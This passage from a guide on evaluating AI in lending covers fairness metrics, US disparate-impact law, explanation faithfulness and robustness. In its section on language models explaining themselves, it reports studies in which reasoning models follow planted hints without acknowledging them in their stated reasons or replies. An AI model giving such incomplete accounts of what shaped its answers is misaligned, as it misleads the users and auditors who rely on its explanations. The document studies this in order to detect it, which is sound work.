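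*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a worked example of how equalizing false positive rates can go wrong. Its two groups have prevalences of 50% and 30%, and the second group has the lower false positive rate. Lowering that group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's, but makes no one in the first group better off. The lender could equalize its rates in the same way by refusing another 736 good payers in group A. A report of equal error rates should therefore always state the rates themselves, before and after the adjustment.

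### Choosing a measure

Since the lender can't satisfy every measure, it should choose one before it sees the results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to pick whichever one its model passes.

The choice of bias metric can begin with the error that does the most harm to the person being assessed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares three cases. When a screening test leads only to a second look, the serious error is to miss someone, so equal false negative rates may matter most. When a court decides whether to detain someone, a false positive means detaining a person who would not have offended, so the false positive rate matters most. When a doctor applies one risk score threshold to all patients, the score has to mean the same thing for every patient, which requires calibration.

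For most applicants, a wrongful refusal is the lender's most harmful error, so the lender should compare false positive rates between groups. Its model does badly on this measure, because good payers in group B are two-thirds more likely to be refused than those in group A. A bad loan also harms the borrower, but the model approves the same share of defaulters in both groups.

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, and sometimes they aren't. An algorithm in the United States was supposed to find patients who needed extra care, but it predicted their future healthcare costs instead. Matos and colleagues write that it underestimated the needs of Black patients because unequal access to care made cost a poor measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered the problem in 2019, calculated that fixing it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected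 for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a calibration test against recorded costs would not have revealed the bias. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with a different measure of need, the patients' chronic illnesses.

A lender's records can have the same fault. If its staff let struggling borrowers in group A postpone a payment but sent those in group B straight to debt collectors, the same difficulty would be recorded as a default only in group B. Suppose 60 of group B's 360 defaulters would have repaid with the same help. The group's real default rate would be 15%, and the true positive rate, false positive rate, precision and calibration calculated for it from these records would all be wrong. The lender could check for this by counting first missed payments, which happen before staff decide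 how to treat the borrower.

When an organisation can't trust its recorded outcomes, Matos and colleagues suggest that measures which ignore them, such as demographic parity, may be more appropriate. However, even a perfect model can fail demographic parity. If the lender's records were accurate, a model that refused exactly the 1,000 defaulters would approve 92% of group A and 82% of group B. Demographic parity is useful for finding gaps that need explaining, but a gap alone doesn't show that the model is unfair.

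### The four-fifths rule and US law

The best-known threshold for bias comes from hiring. Four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a hiring test as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

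Developers have since applied the rule to many kinds of models. The lender approves 66% of group B and 80.2% of group A, a ratio of 0.82, so it would pass. But it refuses 34% of group B and 19.8% of group A, which makes group B's refusal rate 1.7 times as high. The approval ratio is also an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 0.796 to 0.851, so the lender might have failed on another sample from the same population.

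Even in hiring, the rule was only ever a rough guide. Matos and colleagues point out that failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for violating the law on disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact, in the legal sense, if it disadvantages a protected group without intent to discriminate and without adequate justification.

Federal policy on disparate impact has changed sharply in 2026. In credit, the main law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For decades, its implementing regulation included an "effects test", which could make a lender liable for unintentional discrimination. On 22 April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test and stated that the law does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

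Fair-housing groups and two firms that test lending models have sued over the new version of the rule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend it, so lenders must follow it while the case continues. The two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court eventually. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases in August.

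Employment law has changed less. On 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, called the Uniform Guidelines an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to withdraw them, and TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that it voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December.

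That doesn't remove the liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explained in July that workers and state agencies can still sue, and that an employer whose test has a disparate impact must still prove that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Withdrawing the guidelines takes away the standard method for proving this. Some states and cities, meanwhile, are requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

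A US lender therefore has less reason to fear a federal regulator over an unintended gap than it did a year ago. But it would be unwise to stop measuring, because the court may restore the effects test and intentional discrimination remains illegal. The lender still needs to know what its model does and be able to explain why. The ban on intentional discrimination also limits how it can close a gap. If A and B were racial groups, setting a higher risk threshold for group B would mean deciding loans by race. Collecting better information about everyone, or choosing a different model that is equally accurate, is much safer legally.

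In Europe, conditional statistical parity may be the more relevant measure. Matos and colleagues say it aligns with EU non-discrimination law because it allows for legitimate differences between applicants.

### Small groups and overlapping groups

The lender's model appears to catch the same share of defaulters in both groups, 75%, but the figure for group B is based on only 360 defaulters. Its margin of error is about 4.5 points, compared with about 3.4 points for group A, which has 640 defaulters. The margin for the difference between the groups is about 5.6 points, so the true rates could easily be 73% and 77%.

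The 10-point gap in false positive rates is much more certain because it is estimated from thousands of good payers, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. If an evaluator reports both results without their margins of error, the equality looks as well established as the gap.

A small sample makes it easier to pass a test of equality, because a wide margin of error can hide a large gap. If the lender wants evidence that a gap is small, it should decide in advance how large a gap it would tolerate, say five percentage points, and collect enough cases for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit.

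People also belong to several groups at once. The table divides the lender's good payers by sex as well, with invented figures that add up to the same totals.

| Good payers refused | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 634 of 3,680 (17.2%) | 470 of 3,680 (12.8%) | 15% |
| Group B | 123 of 820 (15%) | 287 of 820 (35%) | 25% |
| All | 757 of 4,500 (16.8%) | 757 of 4,500 (16.8%) | 16.8% |

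Comparing men with women shows no difference. Comparing group A with group B shows a gap but is misleading about who is affected. Men in group B do slightly better than men in group A, while more than a third of the creditworthy women in group B are refused.

The lender can't rely on checking every combination. Two sexes and three age bands would divide the 360 defaulters in group B into six sets of about 60, each with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If the lender made 20 independent comparisons at the usual 95% level, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if none existed. It could reasonably name in advance a few combinations where it has some reason to expect harm, and treat gaps found in a wider search as leads to test on new data.

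### What a review of 63 metrics recommends

The most thorough recent review of these measures is Matos and colleagues' *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026), which covers 63 metrics from 42 studies. Only 19 of them were developed specifically for health care, and only one measures the value of the resulting decisions. The review calls the metrics' validation in clinical practice inadequate, but doesn't count how many have been validated.

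The preprint sorts the metrics into those it recommends under certain conditions, those to use with caution and those to avoid:

- It recommends comparing AUROC between groups to see whether the model ranks people equally well in each.
- It advises caution with single-number calibration metrics, and asks for a calibration plot for each group alongside them.
- It considers true positive and false positive rates relevant if evaluators report both, but advises against merging them into one equalised-odds score.
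- It advises against comparing accuracy, F1 or precision-recall areas between groups.

Matos and colleagues generally prefer metrics that don't depend on a threshold, because many thresholds are arbitrary. That is sensible for a model that many hospitals will use in different ways. The lender's case is different because it derived its threshold from its costs and uses it for every decision. Equal AUROCs would not show how likely the lender is to refuse a good payer in group B.

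They also see promise in calculating net benefit for each group. This makes sense for a patient who gains from a correct diagnosis, but it can be badly misleading for a loan applicant. At the 10% threshold, the ordinary net benefit of the lender's model is 0.045 in group A and 0.112 in group B. The model is more valuable in group B because that group has more defaulters to catch, and the benefit goes to the lender. The calculation would measure fairness only if it used the applicants' gains and losses.

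Perhaps the most useful suggestion from Matos and colleagues is to set a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of treating equality as the only goal. AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 differ by as much as 0.70 and 0.60, but a model with the second pair may be too weak to use for either group. A lender could require, for instance, that no group's false positive rate exceed 20%. Group B would fail this test, and the lender could not fix that by refusing more good payers in group A. Groups that all meet the minimum could still differ widely, though, so the lender should also report the difference.

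Few medical researchers have used any of these metrics. Rountree and colleagues examined 45 widely cited papers on predicting heart disease or severe COVID-19, and none evaluated a fairness metric. Some compared AUROC between groups but rarely discussed what the differences meant for fairness. Rountree and colleagues searched for papers in November 2023 and covered only two diseases, so practice may be better in other areas or may have improved since.

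### Bias tests for language models

The lender's email assistant could treat customers differently even though it doesn't approve or refuse anyone. For example, it might offer one struggling borrower a payment plan and send another a warning about debt collectors.

Many published tests measure stereotyping in very short answers. A test might ask which of two people in a story committed a crime when the story gives no clue, and count how often the model names the one who fits a stereotype. Such tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but their questions are unlike those that a bank's customers, for example, would ask.

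Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether tests of this kind predict what models write in more realistic use. They took three standard measures of gender bias about occupations, which look at single words, and built matching measures for bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and language-learning exercises. Scores on the standard measures did not correlate significantly with scores on the longer texts, and they were no better than chance at identifying the least biased model for the longer tasks. The study covers one kind of stereotype and models that companies have since replaced, but it gives buyers a good reason to distrust a general bias score.

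A more realistic test can still miss bias if it leaves out details found in real use. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models decide which job applicants to interview. Earlier work suggested that instructing a model not to discriminate could remove the bias, but differences in interview rates of up to 12% appeared when the researchers added ordinary details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates. These differences favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, so a test designed to find only the opposite bias would have missed them.

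The lender can run a paired test on its own emails by taking 500 real requests for help with repayments and making two copies of each that differ only in the customer's name. It then sends both copies to the assistant with the same instructions and account details the assistant will have in deployment. Suppose both customers get the same answer in 430 pairs. In 45 pairs, only the customer with a name typical of group A gets a payment plan, and in 25 pairs, only the other customer does. The gap is 20 out of 500, or 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points.

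Because the assistant's answers vary from run to run, some of those 70 pairs would differ even if the names were identical. The lender should also send pairs of identical copies to measure how often the replies differ when the name stays the same. If a language model marks the replies, the lender should remove the names first, because the model's own bias could create a gap or hide one.

A paired test isolates the effect of the name, but customers in different groups may also write differently. If group B includes many people who write in a second language, the assistant might misunderstand them more often, regardless of their names. To detect this, the lender would need to have staff mark the assistant's replies to real emails from each group, then compare the results.

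## Measuring explainability

A US lender must tell each applicant it refuses the main reasons for the decision. Suppose a letter blames missed payments. Someone checking that explanation could ask:

- Is it faithful? Did missed payments really lead the model to refuse?
- Is it stable? Would a nearly identical applicant get the same reason?
- Does it help? Can the applicant or a loan officer make a better decision after reading it?

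An explanation's faithfulness to the model, its stability and its usefulness to people each need a separate metric. For example, the reason "your predicted risk was too high" would be faithful and stable for every refused applicant but would help none of them. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking faithfulness before testing explanations on people, because it doesn't matter whether users trust an explanation that misdescribes the model.

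### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

An explanation of a single prediction is often either a rationale, which names a few inputs as the reasons, or an attribution, which gives every input a number for its contribution to the result. Most faithfulness metrics work by changing some inputs and rerunning the model. In the formulas below, x is the applicant, s(x) is the model's score for the decision it made, R is the set of named reasons, φ is the attribution and I is a change to the inputs.

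- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). Lower is better, because the named reasons should be enough to produce the decision.
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). Higher is better, because the decision should depend on the named reasons.
- Infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over many changes I. It compares the change in score that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs, so lower is better.

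Suppose a simple model refuses anyone with missed payments or high debt, and this applicant has both. The score is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. "Removing" a reason means replacing it with a harmless value, such as no missed payments.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Missed payments and high debt | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

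The explanation "missed payments" is perfectly sufficient, because missed payments alone would lead to a refusal. It scores zero on comprehensiveness because, without the missed payments, the model would still refuse this applicant for high debt. An applicant who believed the letter might spend a year repairing their payment record, apply again and get another refusal.

If the model instead refused only people with both problems, "missed payments" would score 1 on both metrics, which is the worst possible score for sufficiency and the best possible for comprehensiveness.

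Infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator tries. In the first model, changing one input at a time never alters the decision, so the attribution with a perfect score gives zero to both inputs, which implies that neither mattered. If the evaluator also tries changing both together and weights the three changes equally, the best attribution gives each input one third. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, would give each one half and score slightly worse.

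### Metrics that rank explanations in opposite orders

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such disagreements can reverse the ranking of two explanations. They construct a model with four yes-or-no inputs, here labelled a to d, and a case with a score of 20. They compare three attributions of that score, using the top two inputs in each as its rationale.

| Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
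|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| b and c | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| c and d | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different explanation first. The model is fairly ordinary, since switching an input on never lowers its score. The proof doesn't show how often real metrics conflict, but it means a supplier could choose the metric that favours its own explanations.

Shanklin and colleagues find three choices inside every metric of this kind:

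1. Comparisons: which altered inputs will the evaluator run through the model?
2. Assessment: which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour?
3. Aggregation: how will the evaluator combine the results, for example as an average or a correlation?

They rewrite eight existing metrics in these terms and conclude that the metrics mostly disagree because they test different claims. The explanation "missed payments" could mean that missed payments were enough for a refusal, or that the refusal depended on them. Faithfulness requires the claim to be accurate but doesn't determine which claim the explanation makes. An evaluator has to decide that based on the explanation's purpose.

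### The reasons US lenders must give

Their case study is this letter of reasons, known as an adverse action notice. According to the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and can choose its own method for selecting reasons. The 2026 rule that removed the effects test did not change these duties, and neither did the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's withdrawal in 2025 of its guidance on applying them to complex algorithms.

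Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure works roughly like this:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values, one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the score.
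4. Average each factor's effect over every possible order of switching, then name the factors with the largest averages.

The choice of reference profile can change the reasons an applicant receives. The bank's researchers illustrated the method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval line, because applicants should learn from the letter where they fell short of approval. Otherwise, an applicant with an ordinary income might read that income was the problem, even though the lender approves many people who earn the same.

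They are less sure how to treat factors that work together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries. If the figure for credit use was wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, but the applicant would have no reason from the letter to check it.

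Comprehensiveness would lead to a better letter here, because correcting late payments and credit use lowers the score by 7, while correcting late payments and enquiries lowers it by 5.5. But ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fail in the earlier example, where changing only missed payments or only high debt makes no difference. Testing the whole list of reasons together is safer.

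The fictional lender could do this for all 2,264 refused applicants. For each one, it would set every named factor to a value typical of applicants it only just approves, then run the model again. If 1,811 applicants then fell below the 10% threshold, changing the named factors would reverse 80% of refusals. For the other 453, the lender should check whether it has left out a principal reason.

### Testing on models with known workings

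Researchers can build small neural networks in which the reasons for each output are known, whereas the true reasons can't simply be read out of a large network. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs such small networks with artificial data. One network outputs a refusal if either of two conditions holds, as in the lending example. In another, one input cancels the effect of a second, much as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. A third has inputs that don't affect the predicted class.

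These tests are good at exposing mistakes. A method is wrong if it assigns importance to an input that the network doesn't use, whichever claim the explanation makes. The paper also reports a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented an explanation method.

This partly answers the worry that faithfulness depends on the evaluator's choices, because some errors are errors under any reasonable choice. But when either missed payments or high debt alone would have led to a refusal, knowing how the model works doesn't determine how much of the refusal to attribute to each, so the test's designers still have to decide what answer to expect. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues warn that artificial tests can identify incorrect methods but can't confirm that a method is correct. A method that passes on a small network may fail on the lender's model.

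Researchers can test the metrics in the same way. In 2025, Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested faithfulness metrics on decision trees, whose reasoning is easy to trace, so they knew what a perfect explanation should be. Shanklin and colleagues report that Miró-Nicolau's team judged the metrics too unreliable for real use. If a metric gives a perfect explanation a poor score, the metric is faulty, and choosing a different purpose for the explanation wouldn't fix it.

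### The problem of unrealistic inputs

One likely source of such errors is the way the metrics remove inputs. Suppose an applicant has missed three payments, the last of them 40 days ago. If an evaluator sets the number of missed payments to zero but leaves the date alone, the result is an applicant who can't exist. The training data contains no one like this, so the model's score may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) warns that importance scores based on such inputs can be wrong.

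The problem is worse when inputs are closely related. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked explanations from two methods on data about wines and Californian houses. Both methods failed its faithfulness test 6% of the time on the houses, but 20% and 26% on the wines, which have 11 correlated chemical measurements. Two datasets aren't enough to show that correlation caused the difference, but one would expect this result if it did.

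Researchers have tried several fixes, some of which *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises. A procedure called ROAR retrains the model without the deleted inputs, so that it is trained to handle their absence. But the evaluator is then testing a different model, which may have learned to get the same information from other inputs. A later procedure, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if the developer has trained the model for the kinds of altered input used in the test.

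More realistic replacements can introduce a different error. Suppose the lender's model uses income and ignores postcode. If an evaluator replaces an applicant's income with the incomes of random applicants, postcode correctly gets no credit. But if the replacement incomes come from people with the same postcode, the postcode helps to predict the missing income and gets some credit, even though the model never used it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent of one another.

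An adverse action notice may name only factors that the lender actually scored, so attributing a decision to a postcode the model did not use would be a serious mistake. The lender should therefore use the simpler replacement but change closely linked inputs together, such as the number of missed payments and the date of the last one. Grouping inputs into factors, as the Wells Fargo procedure does, makes this easier.

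### Stability

A common stability metric is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution when the inputs change by no more than a small amount r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ within r of x

An explanation is unstable if an applicant with an income of $40,000 is told that the problem was income, and an otherwise identical applicant with $40,100 is told that it was debt. The explanation method may be at fault, or the model may really treat the two applicants differently. *XAI-Units* includes models that treat similar inputs differently. In a simple version, an input has no effect on the score up to 100, and each unit above 100 raises it. The scores at 99.9 and 100.1 are nearly equal, but a faithful explanation of what a small change would do is different for each.

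A lender could get perfect stability by giving every applicant the same reason. Stability is therefore useful mainly for choosing between methods that are about equally faithful, and for finding cases that need a closer look.

A lender can also check an explanation by running a second explanation method on the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both explanations rank the features in the same order of importance, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. If the two methods give different main reasons for a refusal, the lender should find out why before sending the letter.

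### Do explanations improve decisions?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people ten difficult visual puzzles each. One group of 20 worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw an AI system's answer, which was right for six of the ten puzzles. One of these groups saw only the answer, while the other three also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the important parts of the image, or the AI's probability for each option.

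All four groups, with accuracy from 53.5% to 60.5%, did far better than the people working alone, but they did not differ significantly from one another. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, it found no evidence that explanations helped people more than the AI's answer alone, and even the best group was only about as accurate as the AI.

In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw an explanation. Their average confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, they might have concluded that the explanations worked.

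The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty people each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was again right 60% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an explanation written by the AI got 72.5% right. The group with explanations followed the AI's correct answers more often (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%). People who saw explanations by human experts got 55.5% right, significantly lower than with the AI's explanations.

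This may be because readers can check a written argument against the text of a logic question, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. The study didn't test this explanation directly. Still, the findings suggest that a lender should run its own trial, because results from one task may not apply to another.

Explanations can also raise accuracy without making people better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, and half also saw explanations. The explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points.

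| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. People simply followed the AI more, which raised their accuracy because it was usually right. Following it every time would have given 67% accuracy, higher than any group reached. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the gain would have been about one point.

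Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that ratings of trust measure neither, because someone can trust a system highly without noticing its mistakes. The paper reviews 22 studies that measured reliance objectively. Seven reported that an intervention, such as adding explanations, made reliance more appropriate, five reported a negative effect, and six found no clear effect. The participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so the results may not apply to experienced loan officers.

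Fluent explanations may make over-reliance worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three-quarters also saw its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase in reliance came from wrong predictions. That last finding is less certain because it comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis.

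### The most an explanation could be worth

Before paying for a trial, a lender can estimate how much there is to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They begin with a ceiling:

Greatest possible gain = best expected result using the case information − best expected result without it

The fictional lender's errors cost $900 per applicant when it has no information about individuals and $376 when it uses the model. If nobody could use the application files better than the model does, the files are worth the difference, $524 per applicant, and no explanation of them can add more than that.

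Suppose loan officers who see the model's predictions without explanations make decisions that cost $420 per applicant, and explanations could reduce that cost by at most $44. If a randomised trial shows that explanations reduce the cost to $410, they save $10 per applicant, less than a quarter of the possible saving. The lender can compare this saving with the cost of the extra time officers spend reading the explanations.

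Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has all the inputs and the prediction. A program calculates the explanation from them, so the explanation contains no new information about whether the applicant will repay. It can only help real people use information they would otherwise have missed or misjudged. This may be one reason why many trials show no benefit.

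The calculation includes only outcomes that someone has chosen to count. A refused applicant may benefit greatly from learning about a mistake in their credit file, but the lender's costs wouldn't reflect that benefit.

### When language models explain themselves

A language model can write reasons for its answer, often as a long chain of reasoning before it replies. These reasons may read like a record of how it reached the answer but leave out what influenced it. Researchers test this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a note that a professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the note.

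In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the least faithful model and 89.9% for the most faithful. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025. The new results show that such low rates are not universal, though even the most faithful model failed to acknowledge the hint in about one case in ten.

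The rate also depends on the hint. The models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that referred to an answer they had supposedly given before. The classification method matters as well, since three methods applied to the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A buyer comparing two models should therefore insist on the same hints and the same classifier for both.

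Customers normally see only the final reply. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young looked at 10,506 cases in which a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested, and searched the reasoning and the reply for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
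| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful model in the first study, used words about the hint in its reasoning but not in its reply in 92.5% of cases. Someone who read only its replies would rarely have learned about the hint. Word searches can miss acknowledgments phrased in other words and can count words such as "pattern" or "source" used for an unrelated reason, so the exact shares are less reliable than the large gap between reasoning and reply.

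Planting a hint can reveal that an explanation is incomplete, meaning it leaves out a real influence on the answer. An explanation can also be unsound, meaning it cites something that had no effect. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) offers a partial remedy for incomplete explanations. A second model deletes everything from the question that the explanation didn't mention, and the first model then answers the shortened question. If the second model correctly identifies what to delete, anything left out of the explanation can no longer affect the answer. The method improved faithfulness on two datasets, but it doesn't correct unsound explanations.

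For its email assistant, the lender could use the paired test from the section on bias. If changing only a customer's name repeatedly changes whether the customer gets a payment plan, and the assistant's stated reasons never mention the name, those reasons are incomplete. Tests with planted influences can only reveal omissions that someone thought to test for, so a high score isn't evidence that the assistant reports everything that affects its answers.

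### Choosing by user

The best metric depends on what someone will do with the explanation.

| User | Purpose | Metric to put first | Common wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Finding faults in the model | Infidelity, on realistic changes to the inputs | Whether the explanation looks sensible |
| Decision-maker | Deciding individual cases | Cost or accuracy of decisions, in a randomised trial with and without explanations | Ratings of trust or clarity |
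| Affected person | Correcting or contesting a decision | Share of decisions that correcting the named reasons would reverse | Sufficiency |
| Auditor | Finding reasons that the organisation left out | Comprehensiveness, which the auditor calculates independently | The supplier's own faithfulness score |

A developer who suspects that a skin-lesion network relies on surgical ink needs to know how much the network's prediction would change without the ink. Before using an explanation method to estimate this, the developer should test the method on small models whose workings are known.

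A trial of explanations should report loan officers' decisions separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Otherwise, the lender might mistake following the AI more often for better judgment. If explanations don't improve decisions, loan officers may be better off seeing only the prediction and its probability.

Applicants also have to understand the reasons, so the lender should ask some of them to say in their own words what they would change or check. A letter could name the right factors and still fail because applicants don't understand the term "credit utilisation".

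An auditor has to consider that the lender may prefer harmless-sounding reasons. If a lender refused someone because of their ethnicity but blamed missed payments in the letter, the explanation could still be sufficient, because missed payments alone might have been enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness would expose the problem, since the model would still refuse the applicant with the missed payments removed. The auditor also needs group error rates.

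Auditors can do this only if they can run the model and know how the lender produced its explanations. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such details. The most useful details for an auditor are probably the reference profile, the treatment of missing inputs and the way the method changes inputs. The auditor can then repeat the calculation with another reasonable reference profile and see whether the lender would have given the applicant different reasons.

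## Measuring robustness and reliability

The lender chose its threshold, compared its groups and checked its refusal letters on the same 10,000 applicants. Next year's applicants may have less secure jobs, their files may contain mistakes, and a few may lie. A system can cope well with one of these changes and badly with another, so a claim that it is "robust" means little unless it specifies the change.

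### Robust to what?

| What changes | Example at the lender | Suitable metric |
|---|---|---|
| The population | A recession raises the default rate | Cost of errors in the new population, worst-group score |
| The quality of the inputs | A credit agency leaves out some missed payments | Performance ratio |
| The wording | Customers ask the same thing in different ways | Share of requests handled correctly in every wording |
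| The tools | The customer database stops responding | Performance ratio |
| The user's intentions | Someone tries to make the email assistant reveal another customer's data | Attack success rate, worst-case error within a bound |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, similarly divides agent robustness into robustness to attacks, infrastructure failures, changes in the operating environment and changes in the instructions.

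The performance ratio is the score under changed conditions divided by the score under normal ones. The image networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained fell from 75.9% accuracy to 19.7% on pixelated images, a ratio of 0.26. Accuracy can also drop drastically when inputs are missing. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, give the example of a program that recognises people's activities from two motion sensors, one of which may switch off to save power.

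A high ratio doesn't mean the system is good. An agent that completes 40% of its tasks with or without database errors has a perfect ratio of 1. Gains and losses can also cancel out. If rewording 100 requests makes an assistant fail at eight it used to handle and succeed at eight it used to fail, the ratio is still 1, although 16 results have changed. Comparing the two runs of each request reveals these changes. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), a test of agents on scientific tasks, pairs each disturbed run with a clean one, keeps the instructions, tools and settings the same, and repeats both three times.

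The worst-group score is the score for the group that the system serves worst. The lender's model refuses 16.8% of good payers overall, but 35% of good payers who are women in group B. That 35% is also the highest the overall rate can reach if the mix of applicants changes, provided that the rates within the four groups of men and women stay the same.

### Tested and guaranteed robustness

Averages suit accidental errors, which seldom hit the most damaging place. But an applicant who lies can choose the lie that helps most, so the lender also needs to know the worst case. A common metric is robust accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right under every change to the inputs within a stated limit r:

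robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min 1[f(x′) = y], over all x′ within r of x

Here f(x′) is the model's decision on the altered inputs, y is the right decision, and 1[ ] equals 1 if the two decisions match and 0 if they don't.

For a simple model, the lender can calculate the worst case exactly. Suppose a scorecard adds 0.4 risk points for every $1,000 less in income and 0.7 points for every $1,000 more in debt. If applicants might misstate their income by up to $2,000 and their debt by up to $1,000, the score can move by at most 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 points. An applicant whose score is more than 1.5 points from the threshold will get the same decision despite any misstatement within those limits. This is a mathematical guarantee that requires no testing.

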